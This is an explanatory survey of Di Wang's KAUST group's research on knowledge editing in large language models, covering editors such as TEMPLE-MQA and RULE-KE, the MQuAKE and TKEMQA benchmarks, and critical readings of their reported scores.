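# Di Wang's research on knowledge editing in large language models

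## Knowledge editing and why Di Wang's group took it up

Knowledge editing means changing chosen facts that a large language model states, without retraining the whole model. A model learns facts from text its developers collected before some date, and stores them in billions of numerical weights. If a fact later changes, or the model had it wrong from the start, nobody can correct it by changing a line in a file. A method for correcting facts in the model is called an editor.

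Di Wang is an assistant professor of computer science at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. He leads the Provable Responsible AI and Data Analytics (PRADA) Lab, which, according to the lab, dates to 2021. He came to knowledge editing from privacy research. The selected publications on KAUST's *Di Wang* page all concern differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the result of an analysis barely depends on whether any one person's data was included. On his homepage, Wang now describes his aim as giving machine learning "controllable and editable memorization" of data, concepts and knowledge. He lists differential privacy under data, along with machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples from a finished model. Explainability and fairness come under concepts, and knowledge editing comes under knowledge. Editing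 is similar to unlearning in that it removes old content, but it must also replace that content with something new.

Wang is the last author on the editing papers. He and Lijie Hu, who finished a doctorate under him in 2025, are corresponding authors on all four main ones. Keyuan Cheng is first or joint first author of three: TEMPLE-MQA (an editor for facts with dates), RULE-KE (an add-on that carries an edit over to related facts) and COMPKE (a test with harder questions). Muhammad Asif Ali, a member of the lab until August 2024 according to PRADA Lab, is a co-author of those three. Zhuoran Zhang of Peking University is first author of the fourth, IFMET, which edits weights. Hu lists TEMPLE-MQA in *Selected Publications* under the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024, IFMET under the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, and COMPKE under the Findings of the Association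 for Computational Linguistics, also in 2025.

### One edit and what follows from it

Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. An edit is a request to replace the object o with a new object o*, written (s, r, o → o*).

Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing*, the TEMPLE-MQA paper, explain the difficulty with the change of US president in 2021. The edit is (United States, president, Donald Trump → Joe Biden). Now somebody asks who the president's spouse is. Before the edit, the answer rested on two facts:

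(United States, president, Donald Trump), (Donald Trump, spouse, Melania Trump)

After it, the answer rests on two others:

(United States, president, Joe Biden), (Joe Biden, spouse, Jill Biden)

The edit did not change who is married to whom, so the model may already have had the fact about Jill Biden. It only has to start its second step from a different person. But the question does not contain Biden's name, so the model must identify him by itself.

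A question of this kind is a multi-hop question, which rests on a chain of facts ⟨(s₁, r₁, o₁), …, (sₙ, rₙ, oₙ)⟩ where each object is the next subject (oᵢ = sᵢ₊₁). The question gives s₁, and the answer is oₙ. An edit that replaces oᵢ with oᵢ* gives the next step a new subject, which changes the steps after it and leads to a new final answer oₙ*. The changes that one edit forces in the answers to other questions are called its ripple effects.

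### Rewriting the weights

Parameter-based editing changes the model itself. The obvious method is fine-tuning, which trains the model a little more on the new statement, but this damages other facts the model has learned. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) tested fine-tuning on GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. The model learned the new fact every time, but then got nearly 90% of "neighborhood" prompts wrong. These prompts ask about similar subjects whose answers should not have changed.

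The same paper introduced a more careful method, ROME (rank-one model editing). It first locates the fact. The researchers corrupt the model's input about the subject, restore its internal states one at a time, and watch which restoration brings the right answer back. The decisive states turned out to lie in the middle layers, at the last token (word fragment) of the subject's name, and to come from the MLP, the feed-forward part of each transformer layer. ROME therefore treats an MLP weight matrix W as a store of facts and rewrites one such matrix. As *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) sets out, the update has the form

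W′ = W + u vᵀ

where u is a column vector and vᵀ a row vector. For an input x, the matrix's output shifts by u multiplied by the number v·x. ROME can therefore aim v at the pattern that stands for the edited subject and let u push the output towards the new object. Inputs at right angles to v pass through unchanged.

MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), extends this to many facts at once and spreads the work over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the change to each layer's matrix as

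Δ = (M − WK) Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the input patterns ("keys") for the facts to edit, and the columns of M are the outputs the layer should give for them, so M − WK is the error to remove. C summarizes the keys of facts already in the layer. Because C is inside the inverse, the update is smaller in directions that those facts use heavily. MEMIT handles about a hundred times as many edits as earlier methods, but it writes each fact in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

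ROME and MEMIT are both locate-then-edit methods. PMET, a later refinement, and the group's own IFMET belong to the same line.

### Keeping the edits outside the model

Memory-based editing leaves the weights alone. MeLLo, which Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, proposed as a simple alternative to weight editing, turns every edit into a sentence and stores the sentences in a searchable index. When a question arrives, the model works through a loop:

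1. It writes the first sub-question: who is the president of the United States?
2. It gives a tentative answer from its own weights: Donald Trump.
3. A retrieval program finds the stored edit closest in meaning to the sub-question: the president of the United States is Joe Biden.
4. The model checks whether the edit contradicts its tentative answer. Here it does, so the answer becomes Joe Biden.
5. It writes the next sub-question, about Joe Biden's spouse, and goes round again.

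The retrieval program returns its nearest match even when nothing in the memory is relevant. On the second round it may well fetch the sentence about the presidency again, and the model has to determine that the sentence does not conflict with "Jill Biden".

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argued in *PokeMQA* that splitting the question and checking for conflicts interfere with each other when one prompt handles both. PokeMQA instead uses a separately trained "scope detector" to decide whether a sub-question falls under any stored edit. The detector consists of two small classifiers. The first uses little compute to compare the sub-question with each edit and discards most of the edits. The second reads the sub-question together with each remaining edit. If an edit applies, the language model answers from it, and otherwise from its own knowledge. PokeMQA also looks up the main entity in the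 question and adds a short description, such as "Messi, a human", to help with the first split.

Memory-based editors do not need access to a model's weights, so they work with models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. But they have weaknesses. *MQA-KEAL* (2024), which applies a step-by-step editor to Arabic, acknowledges that a mistake in an early step can carry through to all the later ones and that the method has no effective way to recover. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who can write to the memory can plant false facts in it.

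### MQuAKE and its scores

MeLLo came with a benchmark, MQuAKE, on which Wang's group tests most of its methods. Zhong and colleagues built it from Wikidata, a public database of facts stored as triples. They drew chains of two, three or four facts about well-known entities, removed every chain with a fact that GPT-J could not recall, and used ChatGPT to write three phrasings of a question for each remaining chain.

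The larger part, MQuAKE-CF, holds 9,218 cases with counterfactual (invented) edits. One case changes WALL-E's creator from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, who worked at the University of Glasgow, and moves the university's headquarters to Beijing. The correct answer to "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator?" then changes from Emeryville to Beijing. Invented edits are useful because no model will have learned the new answer in training. Most experiments use MQuAKE-CF-3K, a subset of 3,000 cases with a thousand for each chain length.

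The other part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases with real changes, which Zhong and colleagues found by comparing Wikidata in April 2021 with Wikidata in April 2023. It is a narrower test than its size suggests, because all the edits concern who holds some position and only two questions need four hops. Gu and colleagues counted only 96 different edits in the whole set, against 2,786 in MQuAKE-CF-3K. The test also becomes outdated for models trained on newer text. Zhong and colleagues left the model Vicuna-7B out of this part because its training text had probably included the new facts already.

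The main score is multi-hop accuracy, the share of cases that the edited model answers correctly. A case counts as correct if the model correctly answers any one of its three phrasings. This rule is generous, since a model that answered each phrasing correctly one time in five, independently, would score just under 50%. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) therefore reports accuracy per question as well as per case.

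Multi-hop accuracy also doesn't measure how the model reached its answer. Gu and colleagues therefore added hop-wise accuracy, which counts a case as correct only if every intermediate answer matches the correct chain. In their tests of LLaMA-2-7B on MQuAKE-T, with one case edited at a time, MeLLo scored 97.7% on multi-hop accuracy but only 0.21% on hop-wise accuracy because it was taking shortcuts. However, Cheng, Lin and colleagues report 65.78% and 55.27% for what looks like the same setting, so MeLLo's scores on MQuAKE-T are an unreliable baseline.

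Scores also depend on how many edits are applied at once. Papers report results for batches of one case (which can contain up to four edits), 100 cases, and all cases. With GPT-3.5 as the base model, MeLLo scored 52.1% on MQuAKE-CF-3K with one case at a time and 30.9% with all 3,000. Some cases in the original subset also contradicted one another when applied together. Cheng, Lin and colleagues encountered this flaw with TEMPLE-MQA, and the benchmark's makers fixed it in September 2024.

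What made MQuAKE influential was its verdict on weight editing. These are Zhong and colleagues' results for GPT-J, in percent, with each case edited separately:

| Editor | MQuAKE-CF: edited facts recalled | MQuAKE-CF: multi-hop accuracy | MQuAKE-T: edited facts recalled | MQuAKE-T: multi-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original facts) | – | 40.5 | – | 34.3 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 100.0 | 0.3 |
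| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 100.0 | 0.3 |

The edits succeeded, but the model could hardly use the new facts. Prompting it to write out its reasoning raised ROME's score on MQuAKE-CF to 19.9%, still half that of the unedited model. MeLLo, using the same GPT-J model, scored 38.9% on MQuAKE-CF and 85.9% on MQuAKE-T. Zhong and colleagues concluded that methods that edit weights "hard code" a fact instead of integrating it with the model's other knowledge.

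The group's experiments used GPT-J, which dates from 2021, along with LLaMA-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5. In *COMPKE*, Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025) tested models of the same generation as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-3B. All of these came out in 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a current system would do. The comparisons between methods may apply better to current systems, and researchers still make them using older models and benchmarks. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), for example, edits GPT-J and tests it on MQuAKE.

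### The argument from reliability

The group's papers justify knowledge editing as a way to keep models reliable without retraining them. A model with outdated knowledge produces plausible wrong answers, which Cheng, Lin and colleagues count as a form of hallucination. Retraining would fix this, but it takes far too much computing to repeat whenever a fact changes. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, likewise name the computing demands of training as a primary limitation of these models.

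The argument so far supports finding a way to update a model that takes little compute, but not editing in particular. A system that looks things up before it answers would also meet that need, and memory-based editors are already close to being such systems.

*Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (Cheng, Ali and colleagues, 2024), the RULE-KE paper, addresses edits that leave a model inconsistent. Suppose an edit changes Tom's employer from Amazon to Twitter. If the model still names Jeff Bezos as Tom's boss, it now contradicts itself. That can be worse than being out of date, because people can allow for a model whose knowledge stops at a known date, but checking the edited fact won't reveal that the model is wrong about a related one.

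PRADA Lab describes the field more optimistically. It says that if a model dates an event to 2020 instead of 2021, editing can correct the error without affecting the model's overall functionality. The recall figures for ROME and MEMIT are good evidence that editing can correct the targeted statement itself. But MQuAKE is an odd test of whether editing corrects false answers, because it includes only facts that GPT-J already recalled. An editor therefore overwrites answers that are true or used to be true, and never has to correct one that the model made up. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) argues more broadly that such benchmarks are limited as evidence about real use because they are synthetic.

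Outside Wang's group, Yao, Chen and colleagues grant in *Reflection on Knowledge Editing* that current methods do well on several benchmarks, but still call the field "in its infancy". *ChainEdit* (2025) describes the same failure as Cheng, Ali and colleagues, using a family as the example instead of a company: after an edit changes Alice's father to Carol, the model still names Rose as her mother, although Carol's spouse is Mary. The proposed fix applies the rule that a person's mother is the father's spouse and edits both facts together. That rule often fails in real families, and any method that uses rules to spread edits has to handle such exceptions.

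## Editing facts that hold only for a period (March 2024)

Memory-based editors such as MeLLo fetch the stored fact closest in meaning to a sub-question, and dates have little effect on that comparison. Cheng, Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about who owned Tom's company in 2020. The retriever returns a fact from 2022 because a sentence about the owner in 2022 is much like the question apart from the year.

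An editor can only answer such a question if it has kept the older fact. In the edits described so far, the new object simply replaces the old one, as if Donald Trump's presidency had been a mistake in the training data. Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *History Matters*, separate correcting a fact that was wrong from updating a fact that has expired. An expired fact should stay available for questions about its own period, so they attach a start and an end date to every fact:

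(s, r, o, t₁, t₂) → (s, r, o*, t₁*, t₂*)

TEMPLE-MQA, the memory-based editor that Cheng and colleagues released in March 2024, handles edits of this form in multi-hop questions.

### How TEMPLE-MQA works

Steps 1 to 3 below store the edits. Steps 4 to 7 answer a question, in this case who owned Tom's company from 2018 to 2020.

1. GPT-3.5 rewrites each fact, old or new, as six fields: subject, relation, object, object type, start and end. Obama's presidency becomes (United States, president, Obama, person, 2009, 2017). The type helps to tell Washington the city from Washington the person.
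2. The system looks up other English names for the subject in Wikidata and stores the fact under each of them.
3. It builds a "time-aware graph". The subjects and objects are nodes, and the link between two nodes carries the relation, the object type and the dates.
4. One call to the language model plans the whole path, (Tom, company, company) and then (company, owner, person), and extracts the dates 2018 and 2020.
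5. For the current step of the path, the system discards every link that starts from a different subject or fails a date test.
6. It ranks the remaining links. A small text encoder turns relations and types into vectors. A link's score is the cosine similarity between its relation and the planned one, plus the same measure for the object types.
7. If the best score is above a threshold θ, the system takes the stored object as the answer. Otherwise it asks the language model, giving it the dates. The answer becomes the subject of the next step.

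Unlike MeLLo, TEMPLE-MQA plans every step before it answers any. It needs neither MeLLo's conflict check nor PokeMQA's trained detector.

The single plan carries one pair of dates for the whole question, so it can't represent a question such as where the president of 2010 lived in 1990. The system also never revises the plan. A later editor, CHECK, from *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis*, adds a revision step. It labels each relation's input and output as a person, place or thing, and reorders the relations if they don't fit together.

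The date test in step 5 looks wrong as printed. It keeps a fact only if

fact start ≥ question start, and fact end ≤ question end

which means that the fact's period must lie inside the question's. Take a fact valid from 2018 to 2022 and a question about 2020. Because 2018 comes before 2020, the formula rejects the fact, even though it held throughout 2020. A test for overlap would accept it, requiring only that the fact start no later than the question's period ends, and end no earlier than that period starts. This is a reading of the published formula, and the code may differ.

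The published scores probably can't resolve this. In the benchmark entries that both research groups print as examples, the historical questions use the exact dates of the stored fact, such as "from 2009 to 2017" for Obama, and the literal formula accepts such questions.

### Forgetting the old fact

Methods that edit a model's weights do very badly on historical questions. Yin and colleagues measured this with ATOKE, a benchmark of 8,820 chains of dated facts from YAGO, a database drawn largely from Wikipedia. They ended each chain with an invented future fact so that there was always something new to teach the model. In the single-edit part, an editor replaces one fact in a chain with the next in GPT-J, and the edited model answers questions about both periods. After editing with ROME, GPT-J answered 99.99% of the current questions correctly and 2.41% of the historical ones.

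Their partial fix, METO, can be added to any weight editor. It writes both the old and the new fact into the model with their dates, and makes the model predict the dates from the fact, for example "2017 to 2021" after a sentence about Trump's presidency. METO raised ROME's historical score to 20.25%.

Cheng and colleagues put the memory-based editors through the same test. All the scores below are for GPT-J, in percent, on questions with explicit dates:

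| Editor | Edits applied together | Current facts | Historical facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | one | 99.99 | 2.41 |
| ROME with METO | one | 99.95 | 20.25 |
| MEMIT with METO | one | 86.40 | 30.31 |
| MeLLo | all | 83.78 | 48.19 |
| PokeMQA | all | 90.91 | 62.49 |
| TEMPLE-MQA | all | 97.95 | 97.25 |

The difference in batch size puts TEMPLE-MQA at a disadvantage, since it had to find each fact among thousands. The difference in inputs matters more, because ROME received only the new fact and had to leave the old one intact in the weights, while TEMPLE-MQA had both facts in its graph. TEMPLE-MQA's 97.25% therefore measures how well it looks facts up.

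ATOKE is also lopsided. In *Multi-granularity Temporal Knowledge Editing over Large Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that 83% of it concerns a single relation, which team somebody plays for. So TEMPLE-MQA's matching of relations hardly matters here, although its handling of dates does. To check whether GPT-J really knew the old facts, Zhao, Pang and colleagues kept a case only if the model answered every version of the question about the old fact correctly and every version about the new fact wrongly. This left 144 of the 8,819 single-edit cases.

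So some of the apparent forgetting concerns facts that the model never knew reliably. The effect doesn't disappear, though. On the surviving cases, historical accuracy rose only from 20.25% to 29.86%. (Zhao and colleagues label these as scores for their own editor, but the first figure is identical to the one Yin and colleagues gave for ROME with METO.)

### TKEMQA, with and without the old facts

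All the questions in ATOKE are single-hop. Cheng and colleagues built TKEMQA from Wikidata to combine dates with longer chains. It has 2,000 cases, 500 each for one, two, three and four hops. Every case contains one real change from after 2022, which GPT-3.5 had not seen, and 1,166 cases also contain an invented, undated correction. Each case has one question about the present and two about the past.

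In one case, the editor receives the fact that Chen Chien-jen became Taiwan's head of government in 2023 and an invented edit that makes him a citizen of Algeria. The current question is which continent contains the country where Taiwan's head of government holds citizenship, and the answer is Africa. The historical questions are who led the government from 2017 to 2019 and who led it from 2019 to 2023.

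TKEMQA-HK has the same cases, but also puts the answers to the two historical questions into the memory. Comparing the two versions shows how much depends on this. These are the scores on historical questions, in percent:

| Model and edits applied together | MeLLo, old facts not stored | TEMPLE-MQA, old facts not stored | MeLLo, old facts stored | TEMPLE-MQA, old facts stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
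| GPT-3.5, one | 37.75 | 41.26 | 73.44 | 82.28 |
| GPT-3.5, 100 | 37.19 | 38.75 | 72.63 | 82.22 |
| GPT-3.5, all | 36.57 | 33.11 | 70.75 | 81.61 |
| Vicuna-7B, one | 36.54 | 35.65 | 62.76 | 77.51 |
| Vicuna-7B, 100 | 35.56 | 34.62 | 60.26 | 75.59 |
| Vicuna-7B, all | 32.21 | 34.51 | 56.89 | 75.52 |

Without the old facts, TEMPLE-MQA scores below MeLLo in three of the six settings. Cheng and colleagues attribute the GPT-3.5 result with all edits to MeLLo's conflict check, which can reject an irrelevant fact. If they are right, TEMPLE-MQA's date filter and threshold are letting irrelevant facts through. The drop in score from 41.26% to 33.11% as edits are added also suggests this, because a model with nothing relevant in memory should answer from its own knowledge however many edits are stored.

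Cheng and colleagues describe TEMPLE-MQA as editing "without forgetting historical knowledge". The method doesn't change the model's weights, so it cannot erase anything from them, but it answers historical questions well only when someone has entered the expired facts along with the new ones.

Questions about current facts give better evidence for the dated graph, because old facts in the memory are a distraction there. With GPT-3.5 and all edits, adding old facts cut MeLLo's accuracy from 47.53% to 31.45%, but TEMPLE-MQA's only from 80.50% to 80.09%.

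All of this holds for questions that state their dates. Cheng and colleagues did not test relative expressions such as "the previous president", because TEMPLE-MQA needs explicit dates to tell old facts from current ones. ATOKE does include such questions, and ROME answered 1.56% of the historical ones correctly. Questions with no date are probably more common in practice. If a user asks who the president is, the system may find several presidents in its graph, and the published method gives no explicit rule for preferring the latest.

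### Where the accuracy comes from

TEMPLE-MQA also does well when the facts have no dates. On MQuAKE-CF-3K with GPT-3.5, its multi-hop accuracy was 78.11% with one case edited at a time, compared with 67.27% for PokeMQA and 57.43% for MeLLo. With all cases edited together, accuracy fell to 53.68% for TEMPLE-MQA, 48.87% for PokeMQA and 35.27% for MeLLo.

The size of the lead over PokeMQA depends on the model and the measure. With Vicuna-7B and all edits, it is about 15 points (46.60% against 31.63%). With GPT-3.5 and all edits, hop-wise accuracy is nearly equal (40.05% against 39.77%). Cheng and colleagues took PokeMQA's figures from earlier work instead of running it again, so the small gap with GPT-3.5 means little.

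They credit the results to better plans and better retrieval. TEMPLE-MQA did retrieve more accurately, finding the right stored fact 99.5% of the time with one case edited and 87.8% with all cases edited, compared with 95.2% and 81.5% for PokeMQA. But only 78.11% of its answers were right with one case edited, so most of the errors there must come from bad plans or from the model's own knowledge.

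An ablation, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, gives these results for GPT-3.5 on MQuAKE-CF-3K:

| Version | Accuracy, one case edited | Accuracy, all cases edited |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.11 | 53.68 |
| Without filtering by subject | 77.96 | 44.09 |
| Without comparing relations | 77.78 | 49.53 |
| Without comparing object types | 78.08 | 50.10 |

None of these components matters much when the memory holds only a handful of facts, but when it holds thousands, filtering by subject matters most. The ablation does not test the two ideas that set TEMPLE-MQA apart, the single plan and the date filter. Cheng and colleagues considered the plan too central to remove, and they ran the ablation on MQuAKE, where the edits have no dates to filter by.

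Planning in one call also saves time and money. On two-hop questions, TEMPLE-MQA took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 9.0 for MeLLo and 10.3 for PokeMQA. On four-hop questions, it took 7.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 and 18.9. Cheng and colleagues report average cost savings of roughly 80%. Their dollar amounts, $0.15 to $1.61 per question, look far too high for single questions to GPT-3.5, so the ratios are safer to use.

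### Edits that contradict each other

TEMPLE-MQA's accuracy on MQuAKE-CF-3K fell quickly as the number of edits grew, but on TKEMQA it hardly fell. Cheng and colleagues traced the difference to contradictory cases in MQuAKE. Case 706 makes the musician Peter Green a citizen of Nigeria and asks for the continent, with Africa as the expected answer. Case 998 makes the actor Gareth David-Lloyd a citizen of Nigeria and moves Nigeria to North America. If an editor applies both cases faithfully, it answers "North America" to case 706, and the benchmark marks this as an error. After the researchers removed the conflicting cases, TEMPLE-MQA's accuracy was more stable than that of the other methods.

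*DeepEdit* (2024), released two months earlier, had already counted 998 cases, out of 3,000, whose answers were broken in this way, and it offered a reduced benchmark of the other 2,002. The match between 998 and the case number above is a coincidence.

The fullest audit is *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* by Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), whose first author is not the Zhong of the original benchmark. They found the same 998 cases when all 3,000 are edited, but only 14 when 100 are edited and none when just one is. They also found 672 cases where all three phrasings of the question leave out part of the chain. For example, one question is meant to ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer but only asks which religion Mohler follows.

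If all 998 conflicts cause answers to be marked wrong, a perfect editor would score about 67% with all edits, so TEMPLE-MQA's 53.68% is much closer to the maximum than it looks. The flaw also lowers the scores of good editors more than those of weak ones, because a weak editor often misses the conflicting fact. Zhong, Lu and colleagues tested this using Vicuna-7B with 1,000 cases edited. On the repaired benchmark, MeLLo's score stayed at about 14%, while that of their own editor, GWalk, rose from 36.07% to 57.37%.

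The new tests did not include TEMPLE-MQA because its code was not publicly available in time. GWalk is the nearest substitute. Like TEMPLE-MQA, it stores edits as a graph, plans the chain of relations in advance, looks for a matching subject and then a matching relation, and uses a similarity threshold. It does not use dates, object types or Wikidata aliases. Its strong results indirectly support the part of Cheng and colleagues' design that does not involve dates.

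The audit raises two further doubts about results on MQuAKE. Researchers normally score only the edited cases, so they could miss damage an editor does to answers to unedited questions. Some editors also draw on Wikidata, the source of MQuAKE, which may give them an advantage they would not have elsewhere. Zhong, Lu and colleagues raise this second concern about other methods, but it also applies to TEMPLE-MQA, which takes its aliases from Wikidata.

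*Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* objects that editors like TEMPLE-MQA work only where a knowledge graph is available. This objection is less convincing, because TEMPLE-MQA builds its graph from the edits and needs outside data only for the aliases.

### Later work on dates

Researchers have since looked into why weight editors lose the past. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, traced how LLaMA-3-8B recalls 500 dated facts. The early MLP layers, where locate-then-edit methods write, retrieve information about the subject almost regardless of the date. Later layers then use the date to choose the answer. If k_old and k_new are the inputs to the edited layer for the two dates, an edit ΔW satisfies

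‖ΔW k_new − ΔW k_old‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖k_new − k_old‖

and when the two inputs are nearly equal, the edit has nearly the same effect for both dates. Huang and colleagues call this a geometric limit that no better optimizer can overcome, which seems too strong. They measured a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 between the subject's representations under the two dates. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.97 are still about a quarter of that length apart, so the bound shows that separating them is hard, not that it is impossible.

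Their editor, PRISM Edit, leaves the model's layers after that one to separate the dates. It searches for one vector that leads to the old answer when the prompt has an old date and to the new answer when it has a new date or none. On LLaMA-3, PRISM Edit beat the best competing method by 33.7 points on undated questions about the current fact, the kind for which TEMPLE-MQA has no clear rule. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) supports the idea that the model has its own mechanism for handling dates. It identifies attention heads that are active for time-dependent facts and inactive for others, and shows that adding to their activations can change which year's answer the model recalls.

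Zhao and colleagues combine the two families of methods. Their editor, SPIKE, keeps a table of small adjustments indexed by subject, relation and date, and injects one into the model only when a question matches its entry. Otherwise SPIKE leaves the model unchanged, so the old facts stored in it remain available. On their own benchmark, where they had confirmed that GPT-J contained the old facts, SPIKE scored 84.37% on current facts and 85.01% on historical ones. The best historical score for a weight editor with METO was 26.55%. They did not compare SPIKE with TEMPLE-MQA.

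They also argue that years are too coarse a unit. Donald Trump's second term began on 20 January 2025, so "the president in 2025" has two answers. TEMPLE-MQA's published examples have the same ambiguity because they use whole years. In the Taiwan case above, two heads of government match a question about 2019. SPIKE stores days and months where it has them and falls back to coarser dates if it finds no match.

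Knowledge-editing tests can go out of date, because newer models may already know the "new" facts. In *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five unedited models the questions in MQuAKE-T, and the models answered between 35% and 76% correctly. TKEMQA probably has the same problem by now, since its "new" facts date from soon after 2022.

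Their replacement, CRAFT, draws on Chinese official statistics and company accounts, and anyone can rebuild it from newer releases. The five models had learned at most 1.8% of its facts. When edits were made one after another, editors that change a model's weights, such as ROME, rarely succeeded and gradually damaged the model. Tang and colleagues' editor, KEDAS, stores each edit in several wordings, including one with aliases, and uses the original model when a trained filter finds no relevant edit.

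CRAFT also contains questions that a chain of lookups cannot answer. For example, one pair of edits gives a company's total assets and total liabilities, and the question is about its debt ratio. Neither fact can be used to look up the other, so an editing method has to retrieve both and divide the liabilities by the assets.

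## Questions that step-by-step methods get wrong (May 2024 to June 2025)

An editor that splits a question into steps has to identify those steps, which is hard for questions like CRAFT's about the debt ratio. Between May 2024 and June 2025, Wang's group released three papers on related difficulties. In some questions, a single word such as "boss" implies several steps. Others have several correct answers at each step, which the editor must combine or filter.

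### Tom's boss

In the RULE-KE paper's example, Tom moves from Amazon to Twitter. The question about his boss names only one relation, so there is no obvious way to split it. MeLLo would probably ask the model the whole question, get "Jeff Bezos", and then retrieve the edit about Twitter, which doesn't openly contradict that answer. Cheng and colleagues call the new boss a correlated knowledge update, meaning another fact that must change because of the edit. MQuAKE mostly misses this kind of ripple effect because its questions spell out the chain of relations.

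RULE-KE works out such facts in advance and gives them to an existing editor as extra edits. It uses rules like this one:

company(z₀, z₁) ∧ owner(z₁, z₂) → boss(z₀, z₂)

If Tom's company is Twitter and Twitter's owner is Elon Musk, then Tom's boss is Elon Musk. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program called AMIE-3 mines rules from Wikidata. Each rule gets a support value α between 0 and 1, which Cheng and colleagues treat as the likelihood that the rule is true.
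2. For each edit, a text encoder compares the edited relation with the conditions of every rule. The system uses a rule if its best similarity multiplied by α is above 0.8. An edit to whom Tom works for would match the "company" condition above.
3. The edit fills in two of the rule's variables, here Tom and Twitter. Forward tracking finds the later ones by asking who owns Twitter. Backward tracking finds any earlier ones. At each step the system checks the stored edits first, and asks the language model only if none applies.
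4. The system adds the conclusion as a new edit, (Tom, boss, null → Elon Musk), where "null" means that the old object doesn't matter.

Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the system never uses a rule with support below 0.8. But it applies a rule with support of 0.9 wherever the relation matches, even in cases that are exceptions to the rule.

Backward tracking is the weak point. If the edit changes Twitter's owner instead of Tom's company, the system must find the thousands of people who work at Twitter. Cheng and colleagues found that many-to-one relations of this kind caused most of the backward failures they examined. Since the published procedure returns one entity at each step, it would update the boss of at most one employee.

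### A test made from the same kind of rules

To test RULE-KE, Cheng and colleagues built RKE-EVAL, a set of 2,947 questions based on 17 rules. They took chains of facts from Wikidata, added invented edits, and merged two linked relations into one, so that "Tom's father's wife's company", for example, becomes "Tom's mother's company". One edit makes Albert Einstein the US head of state, and the question is who the first lady's father is. The model has to work out that the first lady is now Elsa Einstein, whose father was Rudolf Einstein.

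The questions cover four cases: an edit to the first condition of the rule (1,082 questions), the second (891), both (609) or neither (365).

The abstract reports gains of up to 112.9% for memory-based editors and 92% for weight editors. These are relative gains, and the scores behind them are much less dramatic. The table gives multi-hop accuracy in percent, without and with RULE-KE:

| Model and editor | Cases edited together | RKE-EVAL | MQuAKE-CF-3K |
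|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, PokeMQA | one | 19.81 → 42.18 | 39.13 → 51.17 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, TEMPLE-MQA | all | 14.19 → 27.70 | 41.33 → 42.17 |
| GPT-3.5, TEMPLE-MQA | one | 37.29 → 65.21 | 75.08 → 80.73 |
| GPT-3.5, TEMPLE-MQA | all | 33.56 → 54.68 | 53.12 → 58.03 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, MEMIT | one | 15.14 → 29.07 | 14.33 → 18.67 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, MEMIT | all | 0.54 → 0.95 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

The 112.9% is in the first row and the 92% is in the fifth. In the last row, RULE-KE improves MEMIT's RKE-EVAL score by 76%, from about 16 to 28 correct answers out of 2,947. The gain is small because extra edits can't fix a weight editor that already fails with the edits it has.

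The gains for memory-based editors are large, but RKE-EVAL favours RULE-KE. Its 17 rules were hand-picked from those that Cheng and colleagues mined from Wikidata, and RULE-KE gets its rules from the same source. The test therefore shows that the system can apply such rules, but gives little evidence of how often an ordinary edit needs one. The gains are much smaller on MQuAKE, which was designed without these rules in mind.

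RKE-EVAL also treats rules with obvious exceptions as if they always held. One rule is that a person has the nationality of their country of birth, and another is that a person's native language is the official language of their country. If an edit corrects someone's birthplace and the model's answer about their nationality reasonably stays the same, the test can mark that answer wrong.

The extra edits also have drawbacks. With the threshold at 0.8, the memory grows to about 3.9 times its original size, which makes the right edit harder to find. Accuracy fell slightly on the questions where no edit touched the rule. With memory-based editors, RULE-KE took about four times as long when all cases were edited as when one was. Without RULE-KE, the number of edits hardly affects how long those editors take.

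### Better rules and an independent test

*ChainEdit*, from researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, has nearly the same design as RULE-KE but does not cite it. It also mines rules from Wikidata, queries the model for the missing entities, and edits the implied facts together with the original one. It adds a check on the rules, in which the language model rates each one on a scale that includes "true", "usually true" and "sometimes true". The system keeps only rules rated "true" or "usually true", which reduced 3,120 candidates to about 180.

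These results are better evidence for the approach than those on RKE-EVAL, because the questions come from RippleEdits, a benchmark by a different group. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT's accuracy on logically implied facts rose from 18.6% to 58.7%. Its success rate on the requested edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT performs poorly when several edits share a subject, and implied facts often share a subject with the original edit. With MEMIT-Merge, a variant that corrects this problem, accuracy on implied facts rose from 19.3% to 61.5%, while success on the requested edits fell only from 98.8% to 98.2%.

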